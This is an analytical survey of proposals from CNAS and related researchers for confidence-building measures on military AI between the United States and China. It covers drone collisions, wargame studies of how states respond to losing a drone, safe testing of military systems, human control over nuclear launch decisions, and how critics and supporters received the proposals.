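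Two days later the Pentagon released video from the drone's camera. It shows a fighter releasing fuel as it approaches and, after a break in the picture, a bent propeller blade. The video is strong evidence against the Russian account, even though nobody was aboard the drone to witness the encounter. The American and Russian defence ministers had already spoken by telephone, but Russia did not accept blame, and its defence minister nominated the pilots for state awards. Russian pilots also harassed American drones over Syria that year.

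The collision is hard to classify as either deliberate or accidental. General Mark Milley, then the senior American military officer, said the harassment was intentional but that he did not yet know whether the contact was. A pilot who meant only to drive the drone away could have misjudged the distance and hit it by accident.

In his article on the draft rules, Shugart writes that the Russian pilots would have violated the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement if the drone had carried a crew. Extending the agreement to uncrewed aircraft would therefore have put Russia clearly in the wrong. But he says in his CNAS report that confidence-building measures probably would not have prevented the incident. The awards suggest that the pilots were doing what their superiors wanted, and a distance rule prevents such collisions only if pilots have orders to obey it.

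### The Navy's test accidents, 2025

On 23 June 2025 a support boat was towing an uncrewed speedboat, built by BlackSea Technologies, out of harbour at a naval base in Ventura County, California. When its engine started, the speedboat surged past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* reports that the Navy ended the test early and asked the Coast Guard and the harbour patrol for urgent help with the rescue. The captain declined medical attention. The Washington Times (2025) published the explanation that the speedboat had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on".

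In another test off California the following month, an uncrewed boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, another uncrewed boat hit the stalled boat's starboard side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone on drone boat collision off California* identified the stalled boat by its appearance as a Corsair, made by Saronic, and the other as a BlackSea boat.

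A person with direct knowledge told the Reuters reporter David Jeans that both accidents resulted from software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and outside autonomous software. The Pentagon then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the suppliers of that software.

The July collision is a small example of the problems Horowitz and Scharre expect when systems interact. Both boats were part of the same test, and drones from rival navies would be less likely to avoid such a collision. But tests are meant to find faults before a system enters service, and two accidents do not show how often boats like these would fail on patrol.

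Shugart's proposed signal for a craft that has "gone rogue" would have helped little in June, when the engine started without warning and the nearest person was at the other end of a tow line. It might have helped in July, because the operators knew the stalled boat was in trouble. The collision regulations already prescribe lights and shapes for a vessel that cannot manoeuvre, so there is a precedent for such a signal. But both the software on an approaching boat and the people watching would have to be able to detect it.

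If the June speedboat had capsized a Chinese patrol boat, the United States would have had to persuade Beijing that it was an accident. An incidents agreement could provide a channel for that explanation, and one question in Shugart's CNAS report is how states might share what they learn from accidents and near-accidents. A foreign government is more likely to believe that a collision was an accident if the navy responsible routinely reports its accidents openly. But journalists uncovered the details of the Navy's 2025 accidents from unnamed sources and leaked videos, and the Navy declined to comment to Reuters.

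### The exercise at CNAS

In September 2023 CNAS held a workshop in Washington to test a draft of Shugart's proposals. According to *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, written by an attendee from Founders Pledge, a charity that helped pay for the workshop, the participants included current and former senior American officials, active and retired senior military officers, diplomatic experts, academics, and AI specialists from leading companies. They read the draft beforehand and discussed its strengths and weaknesses with Shugart and Scharre. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the Wargaming and Crisis Simulation Initiative at the Hoover Institution, then ran a tabletop exercise that she and Shugart had developed.

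The scenario was set in 2030, when China was holding live-fire exercises around the Spratly Islands, which several countries claim in whole or in part. The United States had sent a carrier strike group to support the Philippines. Both sides had large numbers of uncrewed aircraft, ships and small submarines in the area, some controlled remotely and others by software, and war seemed close. Schneider divided the participants into groups and asked each to imagine how the crisis might develop, depending on which measures the two countries had adopted beforehand. Shugart's options for these measures ranged from an American declaration to a set of rules negotiated at length with China.

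Breaking Defense reports that the participants thought the United States and its allies should adopt the rules even if China refused them, or accepted and then ignored them. But they had little confidence that the rules would hold once a crisis was fully under way. Leaders might set the rules aside and use drones for acts they would consider too dangerous with crewed ships, such as blocking a rival's path or destroying one of its craft.

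An exercise like this is a good way to find problems in a draft, because officers and officials can say which provisions they would ignore and why. The Founders Pledge attendee thought this one had exposed several areas for improvement. But the exercise cannot show how likely any outcome is. With only a handful of groups, one forceful participant could cause a difference that seemed to come from the rules. The choices of experts in Washington are also a poor guide to what Chinese leaders would do after losing a drone.

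The scenario also began when the crisis was already severe, so the exercise could not test how well the rules would work in ordinary times, when Shugart expects them to be most useful. The participants' advice to adopt the rules without China was a policy judgement that the game could not have confirmed.

The participants' doubts about a full crisis deserve somewhat more weight. They had just spent hours on the draft with its authors, which would tend to make them sympathetic to it, yet they still expected governments to drop the rules under pressure. The subject was also new. One participant remarked at the end that people had probably spent more hours that day on confidence-building measures for uncrewed systems than in all the time before.

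### Why losing a drone may calm a crisis

Strategists often picture a crisis as a ladder, with each rung more violent than the last. Shugart calls destroying a drone a "half-rung" because it is more forceful than a protest or a close pass, but the side that loses the drone can still respond mildly or not at all. He compares this to the stability-instability paradox, a Cold War idea that nuclear weapons make rivals avoid all-out war but leave them freer to fight in smaller ways. Similarly, he argues, drones may lead to more confrontation, including "bloodless violence", while making it easier for governments to stop short of war.

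Two incidents on the Turkish–Syrian border in 2015 fit this idea. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October, and Russia publicly ignored it. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. But the jet was also more valuable, and this was Turkey's second shootdown in two months, so the deaths may not fully explain Russia's stronger response.

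Lin-Greenberg designed a set of wargames to isolate the effect of having a crew aboard a downed aircraft. He recruited 28 people with military experience and assigned them at random to seven teams of three to five. Each team acted as an American military planning cell and had 30 minutes to recommend a response to a shootdown. In the scenario, a missile from the invented country of Katunia had brought down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over neighbouring Dakastan, an invented American ally, and the wreckage had fallen in Katunia. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and the other three that it was a crewed MC-12 and all four people aboard had died. The rest of the scenario was identical.

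**What the seven teams proposed and discussed**

| | Teams that lost a drone (4) | Teams that lost a crewed aircraft (3) |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Proposed a military recovery operation | 1, only "if easy" | 2 |
| Wanted to weaken Katunia's forces | 0 | 3 |
| Wanted to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 |
| Worried about unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |
| Worried about looking weak | 3 | 2 |

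The drone teams preferred diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights and shows of force. Some of their members joked about the loss, and one team agreed that it was "not going to war over a Predator". By contrast, an Army colonel on a team that had lost a crew said "the gloves are off". Most of the drone teams still worried that doing nothing would invite further attacks, perhaps on crewed aircraft.

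If the type of aircraft had made no difference, and three of the seven teams were going to propose strikes anyway, the chance that those three would be exactly the teams that had lost a crew would be 1 in 35, or about 3 per cent. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation. Lin-Greenberg relies more on what the teams said, because he considers seven games too few for statistical conclusions.

He also surveyed 158 American military officers about a similar scenario, asking them to choose one of five responses, from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued or captured, so deaths alone do not account for the difference.

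Lin-Greenberg's evidence on this point is stronger than that from the CNAS exercise, because he compared teams that differed only in whether they had lost a drone or a crewed aircraft. Its relevance to a US–China crisis is less clear. His players were American, and they were responding to an invented country that could hardly threaten the United States. They also advised a commander, whereas political leaders would probably make the decision in a real crisis. When North Korea shot down a crewed American reconnaissance aircraft in 1969, killing 31 people, President Nixon sent a large naval force to the area but did not order a strike. This suggests that the difference between how leaders respond to losing a drone and losing a crewed aircraft may be smaller in practice than in the games.

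### The case that drones invite more risk

If nobody expects a war over a drone, governments may send drones to places where they would not send a crew, and rivals may be quicker to attack them. In *Game of Drones*, a summary of his research, Lin-Greenberg argues that drones make conflict between rivals more frequent but limit its intensity. *The Remote Revolution*, Boston University's account of a talk about his book, describes the first effect as moral hazard, since leaders take more risks when they do not expect to lose lives. Lin-Greenberg reports that players in another of his wargames were more willing to shoot down a rival's drone when they thought retaliation unlikely. Iran's decision to shoot at the Global Hawk and spare the P-8 would be an example, if the Iranian account is true.

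Drones make war less likely overall only if the lower risk per incident outweighs any increase in the number of incidents. Suppose crewed aircraft are involved in 10 serious incidents in a decade, each with a 2 per cent chance of leading to war. The chance of at least one war is then about 18 per cent. If drones replace the crewed aircraft and the chance per incident falls to 0.5 per cent, the decade is safer only if there are fewer than about 40 incidents. With 60, the chance of war rises to about 26 per cent. Nobody has good estimates of these numbers for the United States and China. But an incidents agreement could be useful even if the half-rung argument is right, because fewer incidents would mean less risk at any given chance per incident.

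The chance that any one incident escalates may not stay low, either. Lin-Greenberg expects restraint to weaken if repeated losses begin to impair a military's operations, and a country with few drones may reach that point sooner. The wargames covered the loss of a single aircraft, but in a confrontation between the United States and China, the loss of several surveillance drones at once could look like preparation for a first strike.

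They also covered only cases in which the drone was attacked. The half-rung argument does not apply when a drone kills people on a crewed ship, whether because it malfunctions or because its software mistakes an approach for an attack. In the June 2025 accident, the drone capsized a crewed boat and endangered its captain. A similar accident that killed Chinese sailors could create the pressure to retaliate that Lin-Greenberg's drone teams did not feel.

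Rules that protect drones could also weaken the calming effect that Shugart values. At present, a government can treat a lost drone as lost equipment. If China had promised to give American drones the same protection as crewed ships, shooting one down would also break an agreement, and an American president might find it harder to let the matter drop. Shugart's proposed right to suspend the rules partly addresses this problem. It would work only if a government announced the suspension before attacking, and a government that wanted to surprise its rival would have a reason not to.

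## CNAS advice on military AI talks with China, 2021 to 2026

The survey that Horowitz and Scharre wrote for CNAS in 2021 lists thirteen measures. Three are rules for encounters, which matter only once a drone is near a foreign ship or aircraft: the incidents agreement, the markings and the closed areas. Six others cover decisions militaries make earlier, about how thoroughly to test AI systems and what role to give machines in nuclear forces. The last four are more general and include a code of conduct and talks between militaries. From 2023, Jacob Stokes and various co-authors at CNAS gave American officials more specific advice on which of these subjects to raise with China.

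### Openness about testing

If a military expects its rival to field a new system soon, it may cut its own testing short to keep up, and the rival may do the same. Horowitz and Scharre call this a "race to the bottom" on safety. The pressure tends to be strongest just before and during wars. They suggest this pressure may have hastened the use of poison gas in the First World War. In the Second World War, Germany moved money from proven weapons into jet engines, ballistic missiles and helicopters, none of which matured until after the war.

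Four of their measures might relieve this pressure. Leaders could state publicly that militaries need to test and evaluate AI systems strictly, to check that they work safely and as intended, before fielding them. Governments could publish their testing procedures or agree on international standards for them. Civilian scientists from rival countries could work together on AI safety, much as Americans and Soviets cooperated on the 1975 Apollo–Soyuz space mission.

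A public statement is easy to make, and officials who want more testing could cite it within their own government. A government could go further by publishing its procedures. Horowitz and Scharre base this idea on how the United States handles legal reviews of new weapons, which it encourages other countries to conduct without sharing its own. It could similarly explain who must approve an AI system, and after what kinds of tests, without revealing what the system can do.

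A weapon that malfunctions less often is also a more effective weapon. If the United States helped China test its drones well, fewer would cause accidents, but more would reach their targets in a war. Horowitz and Scharre see this drawback in every testing measure except the public statement. They say a government would have to weigh the two dangers against each other, but they do not say which is worse.

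Whether sharing testing methods with a rival is worthwhile depends heavily on how likely war is. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each year that a fault in the rival's drones causes a serious crisis, and that sharing would halve it. Over ten years, sharing would cut the chance of at least one such crisis from about 18 per cent to about 10 per cent. If the chance of war in that decade is 5 per cent, sharing is worthwhile unless the rival's improved weapons would add more harm to a war than about 1.7 times the harm of a crisis. If the chance of war is 20 per cent, that threshold falls to less than half the harm of a crisis. A government that expects to fight therefore has less reason to share, although its rival is also most tempted to skip tests at such times.

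What the two sides share also matters. Checking that a drone returns home after losing its link prevents accidents and adds little to its fighting power, whereas checking that it can recognise a ship in fog helps prevent accidents and also improves its fighting power. Horowitz and Scharre suggest sharing only high-level information about procedures, which reduces the military risk but gives the rival's engineers less help in finding faults.

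### Human control over nuclear weapons

The first of the two nuclear measures is an agreement that a human must make every decision to launch. It would rule out any "dead hand" that retaliates automatically if an attack kills a country's leaders. Some American officers had already spoken in favour of similar limits. In 2019 Jack Shanahan, then head of the Joint AI Center, said of nuclear launch, "This is the ultimate human decision that needs to be made". Horowitz and Scharre note that bureaucratic interests, as well as concern for stability, may have influenced such statements.

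States that fear losing their leaders in a first strike have a serious argument against banning automated nuclear retaliation, because a machine can guarantee a response if nobody is left to order one. The Soviet Union reportedly built a partly automated system for this purpose, called Perimeter. Such a system could make leaders more patient, because they could be sure of retaliating without launching on an ambiguous warning. Horowitz and Scharre accept that a ban might therefore increase the temptation to strike first or to act on a false alarm.

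This argument assumes that the machine can distinguish dead leaders from leaders who have lost contact. If it cannot, the system that allows leaders to be patient also creates a new kind of false alarm. One objection to the counter-argument is that nobody would believe in a dead hand that its own leaders could not stop. That objection fails because after a successful first strike there might be no leaders left to stop it.

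They expect a country to lose little if another one signs the agreement and cheats, since most states would sign only if they already meant to keep humans in charge. That is reasonable as far as the military balance goes, because the United States would not be giving up anything it wanted. A cheater would also gain less than it might expect, because a secret system cannot deter an attack. The argument is weaker for accidents, since a secret dead hand can malfunction as easily as a declared one.

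Under the second measure, states would not put nuclear weapons on uncrewed submarines, fighters or bombers that return to base. The ban would not cover missiles or other one-way weapons. A crew on board can physically prevent a launch if the software fails or somebody hacks the communications link. Some states might still want uncrewed craft, because they can stay in the air or hidden at sea for long periods and so survive a first strike. Russian officers had raised the idea of an uncrewed nuclear bomber, and Russia was reportedly developing Status-6, an uncrewed underwater vehicle with a nuclear warhead. Analysts usually describe Status-6 as a giant torpedo, so the ban might not cover it.

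Horowitz and Scharre thought states might agree on this measure relatively easily because, to their knowledge, none had deployed such craft. A state could also reverse its decision later if it came to see the craft as both necessary and safe. Shugart included a similar ban in the draft rules he wrote for CNAS (2024).

### Five pathways to greater risk

By 2023, the advice was specifically about China. That March, soon after a Chinese surveillance balloon crossed the United States, *U.S. and China Can Show World Leadership by Safeguarding Military AI* (South China Morning Post, 2023) urged the two governments to go beyond unilateral statements and develop shared confidence-building measures. In July, Stokes and Alexander Sullivan, with Noah Greene, made the case more fully in CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023).

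They set out to reduce "strategic risks", meaning an increased risk of armed conflict or of the threat of nuclear war between the two countries. They avoided the more common term "strategic stability" because it has many competing definitions, some covering only nuclear forces. They identified five pathways by which military AI could increase these risks. Stokes described the pathways in more detail in his testimony the following February (Stokes (2024), in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People’s Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*).

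| Pathway | How it could lead to conflict |
|---|---|
| Many separate improvements that together give China a military edge | Better maintenance, logistics, training and combat systems tip the balance in Beijing's favour |
| Decision-making and information | Leaders have less time to decide, rely on bad inputs, or become the target of large-scale information operations |
| Uncrewed autonomous systems | Leaders use them too readily, misjudge what the other side will find provocative, or face an accident after a malfunction |
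| Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance | AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible in areas where norms are weak, as with some balloons |
| Command, control and communications | Each side becomes better at disrupting the other's communications, so both feel pressure to use their forces before they lose them |

Stokes considered the first pathway perhaps the most likely source of risk, although it is hard to measure and AI would be only one of several causes. Confidence-building measures can do the least about this pathway, because a China strong enough to expect victory might choose to fight. Hotlines and shared rules are more useful against the other four, where the danger comes largely from haste, error or misreading.

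The fifth pathway follows partly from how the Chinese military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), plans to fight. According to Stokes, the PLA sees the networks that connect American forces as their weak point and wants AI to find vulnerabilities in those networks faster than people could. If both militaries expect to lose their communications early in a crisis, they would have little time to consult, so any channel between them would have to be in use beforehand.

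In his testimony, Stokes also described a separate nuclear risk. AI might eventually help a military track mobile land-based missiles and submarines by combining data from many sensors. These uses were still theoretical when he testified, but Chinese experts were already worried that the United States could use them to undermine China's nuclear deterrent. Stokes thought this worry might be one of several reasons China was expanding its arsenal.

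### Constraining China while negotiating with it

In their 2023 report, Stokes, Sullivan and Greene describe three kinds of possible U.S. response. The United States can limit China's military AI while improving its own, manage its own systems responsibly whatever others do, and use diplomacy, with China alone or with many countries, to reduce the risks.

Their nine recommendations draw on all of these. American policymakers should constrain China's progress in AI for military and repressive purposes, build AI capabilities of their own, and put more effort into finding out what the PLA can do. They should develop and follow norms for responsible use, and work on these with allies and in multilateral institutions. The other four recommendations are more directly about preventing conflict:

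- Negotiate risk reduction and confidence-building measures with China on military AI.
- Keep pursuing general arrangements for managing crises with China, despite persistent problems.
- Make military AI a fundamental part of diplomacy with China on nuclear weapons.
- Reduce other dangers that the speed and unpredictability of military AI could make worse.

It is hard to constrain China's military while negotiating with Beijing. Beijing may see little point in reassuring a government that is trying to hold back China's armed forces, or it may demand looser restrictions as a condition of talks. Stokes, Sullivan and Greene deal with this mainly by recommending that the constraints be narrow and avoid "self-defeating steps". Stokes testified that Washington should coordinate its controls with allies and take account of the market, because most AI innovation comes from companies. He approved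 of US semiconductor controls, investment limits and sanctions on PLA-linked firms, and wanted officials to keep updating them as China found ways around them.

The United States can consistently restrict China's access to technology and negotiate with it, because the two policies address different dangers. Export controls are aimed at the military balance, which talks are unlikely to change, but they do not prevent the accidents and misjudgements that talks are meant to address. The United States did both with the Soviet Union, restricting technology exports throughout the Cold War and still signing the Incidents at Sea Agreement.

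Keeping the constraints narrow is harder. Stokes expected many of the PLA's first practical uses of AI to be in maintenance, logistics and training, where the software closely resembles commercial products. Controls strict enough to prevent those uses would also affect much of China's civilian economy, and Beijing would probably not see them as narrow. Stokes discusses building American capabilities, slowing China's progress and engaging with Beijing, but he does not consider whether slowing China's progress makes engagement harder.

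The conflict is sharpest over testing, where the United States would be trying to slow the PLA's adoption of AI while sharing information that could help the PLA's AI systems work. Horowitz and Scharre described this dilemma in 2021, but there is an added difficulty here because the same government would be doing both deliberately.

### Topics for a first round of talks

Confidence-building takes up less of the 2024 testimony than of the 2023 report. Engagement with China is one of the testimony's five recommendations, and Stokes asked Congress to keep its expectations modest. The hearing was about competition with China, which may partly explain the difference. But Stokes was more specific than the report about what the two governments could discuss first. He suggested a risk hierarchy for military uses of AI, an exchange of selected information about testing, and ways to carry out the principle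 that humans must always be in the loop for actions related to nuclear weapons.

Stokes does not explain the risk hierarchy in detail, but it would presumably rank military uses of AI by how dangerous they are, so that negotiators can concentrate on a few. He cites a Center for Security and Emerging Technology study of 343 PLA equipment contracts, which found seven areas of interest in AI. Predictive maintenance would probably rank near the bottom, with automated target recognition and command and control well above it. The two countries might disagree about other uses. Chinese experts would probably put American tracking of their missiles near the top, whereas American officials may regard it as ordinary intelligence work. Even so, each side could learn from a list of disagreements what the other finds threatening.

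The proposed exchange covers only "select" information about testing, and Stokes does not specify which information. The two militaries could begin with how they investigate accidents and whether they retest systems after software updates. This information would be of limited help in building better weapons, and sharing it could make a later claim of malfunction easier to believe.

Nuclear decisions may have been the easiest of the three topics. Stokes expected China to hesitate for some time before using AI for strategic decisions, because the technology was immature and Chinese leaders insist on tight political control, particularly over nuclear weapons. If so, Beijing would give up little by promising human control. He was less certain about the rest of the PLA. Commanders might distrust software whose behaviour they could not explain, but China's leaders might also come to trust programmable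 machines more than their own officers.

### Beyond the final launch decision

In November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans would make the final decision on using nuclear weapons. Three months later, Stokes, Colin Kahl, Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Nicholas Lokker published CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), which covers a much wider range of nuclear risks and includes Russia as well as China.

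They divide the subject into three parts. AI may become part of the systems that warn of an attack and carry orders to nuclear forces. It may change the nuclear balance itself, for example by making missiles or submarines easier to find. And it may entangle conventional and nuclear forces. For instance, a military might use AI to attack a satellite that supports conventional operations without knowing that the satellite also carries nuclear orders. The other side could mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear strike.

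In their view, the danger of a given use depends on the role of humans, whether the AI system is a single point of failure, and whether AI favours attack or defence. The first two factors show why a pledge about the final decision leaves many risks unaddressed. If a president has ten minutes to respond to a warning, and one AI system has filtered all the data behind it, an error in that system could mislead everyone in the room, even though a human still decides. A second, independent warning system would reduce this danger more than another promise about who gives the order.

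Four of the eight recommendations concern talks. Washington should include AI in its nuclear diplomacy and nuclear issues in its AI diplomacy. It should promote norms for the safe use of AI around nuclear forces. It should develop policy and technical criteria for how and when to keep humans in the loop in every process related to nuclear weapons, not only the launch decision. It should also pursue a comprehensive set of arrangements with China and Russia to reduce risks and manage crises.

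Stokes and his co-authors expect all this to be difficult, because American relations with China and Russia had become more strained while those two countries were coordinating more closely. The criteria may be the most useful of the four in the short term, because American officials can write them without anyone else's agreement and will need them for any serious negotiation. Some of the other recommendations also reduce the danger without talks. Better defences for satellites and computer networks, for example, would make attacks on them less tempting and so lower the risk of entanglement.

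### The 2026 case for talks on conventional weapons

In November 2025, shortly after President Trump met Xi in South Korea, three CNAS experts, including Stokes and Scharre, presented cooperation with China as part of competing with it. In the Breaking Defense article *To compete with China on military AI, US should set the standards* (2025), they argued that the Trump administration should build on its predecessor's work on norms, which they considered largely nonpartisan. They argued that American leadership on standards would give Washington leverage over Beijing but would also require working with it.

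In a CNAS commentary published on 4 May 2026, before Trump's visit to Beijing, Stokes and Daniel Remler argued that Trump should reaffirm human control over nuclear weapons. They also wanted experts from both governments to work out what the nuclear pledge means in practice, and the talks to expand to cover conventional weapons. In South Korea, China had raised AI as a possible area for cooperation, but no further discussions had followed.

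The extension to conventional weapons is the bigger change. Neither country has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, but militaries have already used AI to plan and target strikes in the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East. Stokes and Remler say the governments should discuss cases such as an AI system launching a cyberattack against the wrong target, or one country's autonomous drone ship colliding with the other's. Officials who had discussed such cases beforehand would be better able to tell an accident from a deliberate act. Over time, the two sides could move towards shared norms, and the militaries could work out the details in their revived talks.

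The drone ship is the better example to start with, because after a collision both navies know that something happened and each probably has a record of it. The victim of a cyberattack may not know who was responsible, and the attacker can explain the mistake only by admitting to an operation it would rather deny. An incidents agreement of the kind Horowitz and Scharre outlined would provide a forum for discussing a drone ship collision.

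Stokes and Remler call military AI the most tractable AI issue for the United States and China to discuss, because both governments want to avoid unintended escalation. Talks on the misuse of AI are harder because of distrust over COVID-19 and China's surveillance of dissidents abroad. American and Chinese companies are also competing for the same markets, and the two political systems lead to different ideas about how to handle social disruption.

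However, a shared interest does not guarantee that China's armed forces will take part. CSIS's *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI* describes an earlier Chinese refusal to discuss the risks of military AI with the Pentagon. It also notes that China told the United Nations in 2016 and 2018 that it supported a ban on using lethal autonomous weapons, though not on developing them, even as Chinese companies advertised such weapons for export. CSIS concludes that the two militaries need to talk directly, and that statements by China's foreign ministry are no substitute. The 2024 nuclear pledge shows that Beijing will sometimes make commitments, but leaders can make such a pledge without officers having to explain how any particular weapon works.

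### Replies to the critics

Stokes and Remler expect some critics to say that diplomacy encourages Washington to accommodate Beijing. They reply that it is also a way to deliver firm messages. If American officials explain how the United States would respond to a particular act, they may deter it. This depends on China continuing to attend, and Beijing has broken off military talks before to show displeasure. Their reply also leaves out a more specific worry, that an administration eager for an agreement might relax export controls to get one. The commentary does not mention those controls, although they were central to the tension in the 2023 report.

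The other objection is that an agreement would bind the United States more than China. Horowitz and Scharre raised a similar concern in 2021 about a code of conduct. They argued that a country that held back because it trusted others to follow the code would be vulnerable if they cheated, and that democracies are more likely to comply because their bureaucracies check that they do. Stokes and Remler concede that China has a poor record on earlier commitments, including a 2015 agreement on cybersecurity, but answer that the United States already has a policy on the military use of AI, so its diplomats can promote responsible behaviour without accepting new limits on American capabilities.

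That is a good answer for principles the United States intends to keep anyway. Shugart uses much the same reasoning when he recommends that the United States adopt his rules for drones even if China refuses. But under such an agreement, most of the new obligations would fall on China, which gives Beijing a reason to ask for something in return. The agreement could also constrain a future administration that wanted to loosen the policy.

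Stokes and Remler add that the talks would help America's reputation whether or not they succeeded. If China walked out or used them for show, other countries would see which side had acted responsibly. That benefit would depend largely on how those countries judged American conduct. Horowitz and Scharre warned in 2021 that a state damages its own credibility and the norm when it clearly violates principles it has announced. Stokes and Remler cite the American use of AI in campaigns against Venezuela and Iran as evidence of a military lead, but other governments may judge those campaigns by the principles Washington wants to promote.

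The American lead could also affect China's willingness to talk. Stokes and Remler describe China's ambitions for military AI as clear but untested. A military in that position might welcome the chance to learn from a more experienced one, or it might avoid any exchange that could reveal how far behind it was. Stokes and Remler claim only that talks might, at best, keep AI from setting off a crisis and help leaders stop a crisis from turning into a war.

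### CNAS work after May 2026

The two governments have since taken up some of these issues. Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that AI was on the agenda for Xi's visit to the White House in September. In November, the US Treasury secretary said that Trump and Xi had agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans (Lawder and Chiacu 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

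CNAS's discussion of nuclear forces has moved towards how to manage AI within them. In 2019, Shanahan was enthusiastic about military AI but made an exception for nuclear command and control. In his more recent text for CNAS, he discusses how to mitigate the risks of integrating AI into nuclear weapons operations and warns against doing so too quickly. If militaries do integrate AI into these operations, the criteria that Stokes and his co-authors asked for in 2025 will matter more than a general promise of human control.

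In *China's AI Diplomacy Is Working*, Remler puts more weight on rivalry, arguing that the United States must treat its dialogue with China as part of the competition if it wants to keep its lead and make progress on safety. This is a useful warning against giving up too much to reach an agreement. But the talks he and Stokes recommended in May would require officials to admit that a system had failed, or that they did not know why it had acted as it did. Officials trying to win the dialogue will be less willing to admit these things.

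## How researchers, campaigners and Chinese analysts received the proposals

The proposed incidents agreement won support mainly from a small group of American researchers and funders, several of whom had already worked with Horowitz or Scharre. Campaigners who want a treaty against autonomous weapons have a principled reason to object to it. Chinese analysts seldom discuss CNAS's texts directly, but they have written a lot about military AI and about the agreement's model, the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, and some want much the same things as Stokes and Remler.

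### Support in the United States

In its final report of March 2021, the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had appointed to advise it, recommended several confidence-building measures, along with talks with Russia and China on strategic stability. At a CNAS event that week, Horowitz said he was pleased that the commission had taken up some of the survey's ideas. He and Scharre had both been consultants to the commission, so its endorsement was not wholly independent, although Horowitz said that its members "wrote whatever they wanted".

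Two years later, Lauren Kahn, then at the Council on Foreign Relations, brought the proposal to *Foreign Affairs* readers. Horowitz and Scharre had concentrated on how autonomous craft should behave when they meet foreign forces, while *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* (Kahn 2023) focused more on what happens after an accident. Kahn argued that states have no established protocol for accidents involving autonomous systems and need a framework that makes clear who is accountable and gives both sides a way to avoid a conflict. She thought the time was right because the technology was mature enough for military use but still open to influence.

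One weakness of that argument about timing is that governments that write rules early may guess wrongly how a weapon will develop. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) describes how delegates at The Hague in 1899 banned projectiles filled with poison gas but not gas released from canisters, a loophole that Germany used in the First World War. An incidents agreement with yearly reviews, like the 1972 agreement, would at least give governments regular chances to correct such mistakes.

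In 2023 Founders Pledge gave CNAS $100,000 through its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund to study whether an incidents agreement was feasible. It also advised a charitable fund run by Effektiv Spenden to give another $100,000 for the September workshop. Founders Pledge reasoned that great-power war and the spread of advanced AI are both grave dangers, and that military AI involves both. It expected American officials to be more receptive to this subject than to AI safety in general, because it bears directly on national security.

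The work became more urgent shortly before the workshop, when the Pentagon announced its Replicator initiative, which aimed to field thousands of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. The Founders Pledge attendee thought the draft improved on most earlier writing about confidence-building measures for AI because it identified specific clauses that negotiators could change, but recognised that the ideas would matter only if governments carried them out.

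### From drones to foundation models

OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California held a workshop on applying CBMs to foundation models, the general-purpose systems that developers train on vast amounts of data and then adapt to many tasks. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) set out the results in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*. Their co-authors included Michael Depp and Bill Drexel of CNAS, as well as staff from Anthropic and Microsoft.

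The participants proposed hotlines, incident sharing, joint exercises, watermarks on AI-generated content, and the exchange of datasets and safety tests. They also wanted developers to publish "system cards", which describe what a model is for, where it fails and how it performed in testing. On incident sharing, they quoted Horowitz and Scharre's proposal and suggested a database of security incidents caused by foundation models.

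This extension gives up one of the original's main advantages, which is that a navy can see whether a drone keeps its distance. A navy cannot check the accuracy of a system card in the same way. Shoker and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders have difficulty verifying the cards and that rivals may have reasons to exaggerate or understate a model's capabilities. They also leave open which kinds of model behaviour would count as an incident and why anyone would report one, questions that two navies do not have to settle when their vessels collide.

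The workshop's most useful claim for military purposes is that safety research is separate from performance research, so rivals could share their safety work while keeping their performance work to themselves. Helen Toner had made a similar suggestion at the CNAS event in 2021. She cited the precedent of the permissive action link, a lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. She recalled that the United States had given the technology to the Soviet Union because both countries were safer if rogue Soviet officers could not launch.

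An equivalent for drones is harder to find, because many improvements in their safety also make them better weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), Horowitz says that safety measures like permissive action links may be the easiest to agree on, but that it is still unclear how they would work technically.

In a follow-up article, *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration*, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024) offer a more practical idea. If a military has disclosed a weakness in its system and that weakness later causes an accident, other governments have more reason to believe that it was an accident. An enemy could also exploit the disclosed weakness, so a military would probably disclose only faults that it was about to fix or that mattered little in combat.

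Support for confidence-building measures is less broad than it appears from the number of publications. Founders Pledge also funded the Berkeley lab, and Kahn had written several articles with Horowitz. These supporters may well be right, but they did not all reach their conclusions independently.

### Doubts among sympathetic experts

Toner liked many of the measures but thought the United States was neglecting one of the easiest. At the 2021 event she called it an "open secret" that machine learning was good at recommending films but unreliable where mistakes mattered, and asked why American officials did not say so plainly to Russia and China. Horowitz replied that the Pentagon understood the limits better than most people realised, and that the best evidence was what it had chosen not to deploy. Scharre, by contrast, had heard senior leaders largely call for going faster and working out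 the testing later.

Kerstin Vignard, who also spoke at the event, recalled that the United States had drawn heavy criticism for publishing its directive on autonomous weapons in 2012, even though publication was itself a CBM. The first government to explain its policy exposes itself to criticism that silent governments avoid. She still favoured public declarations, which she thought Washington could use to press its allies to follow.

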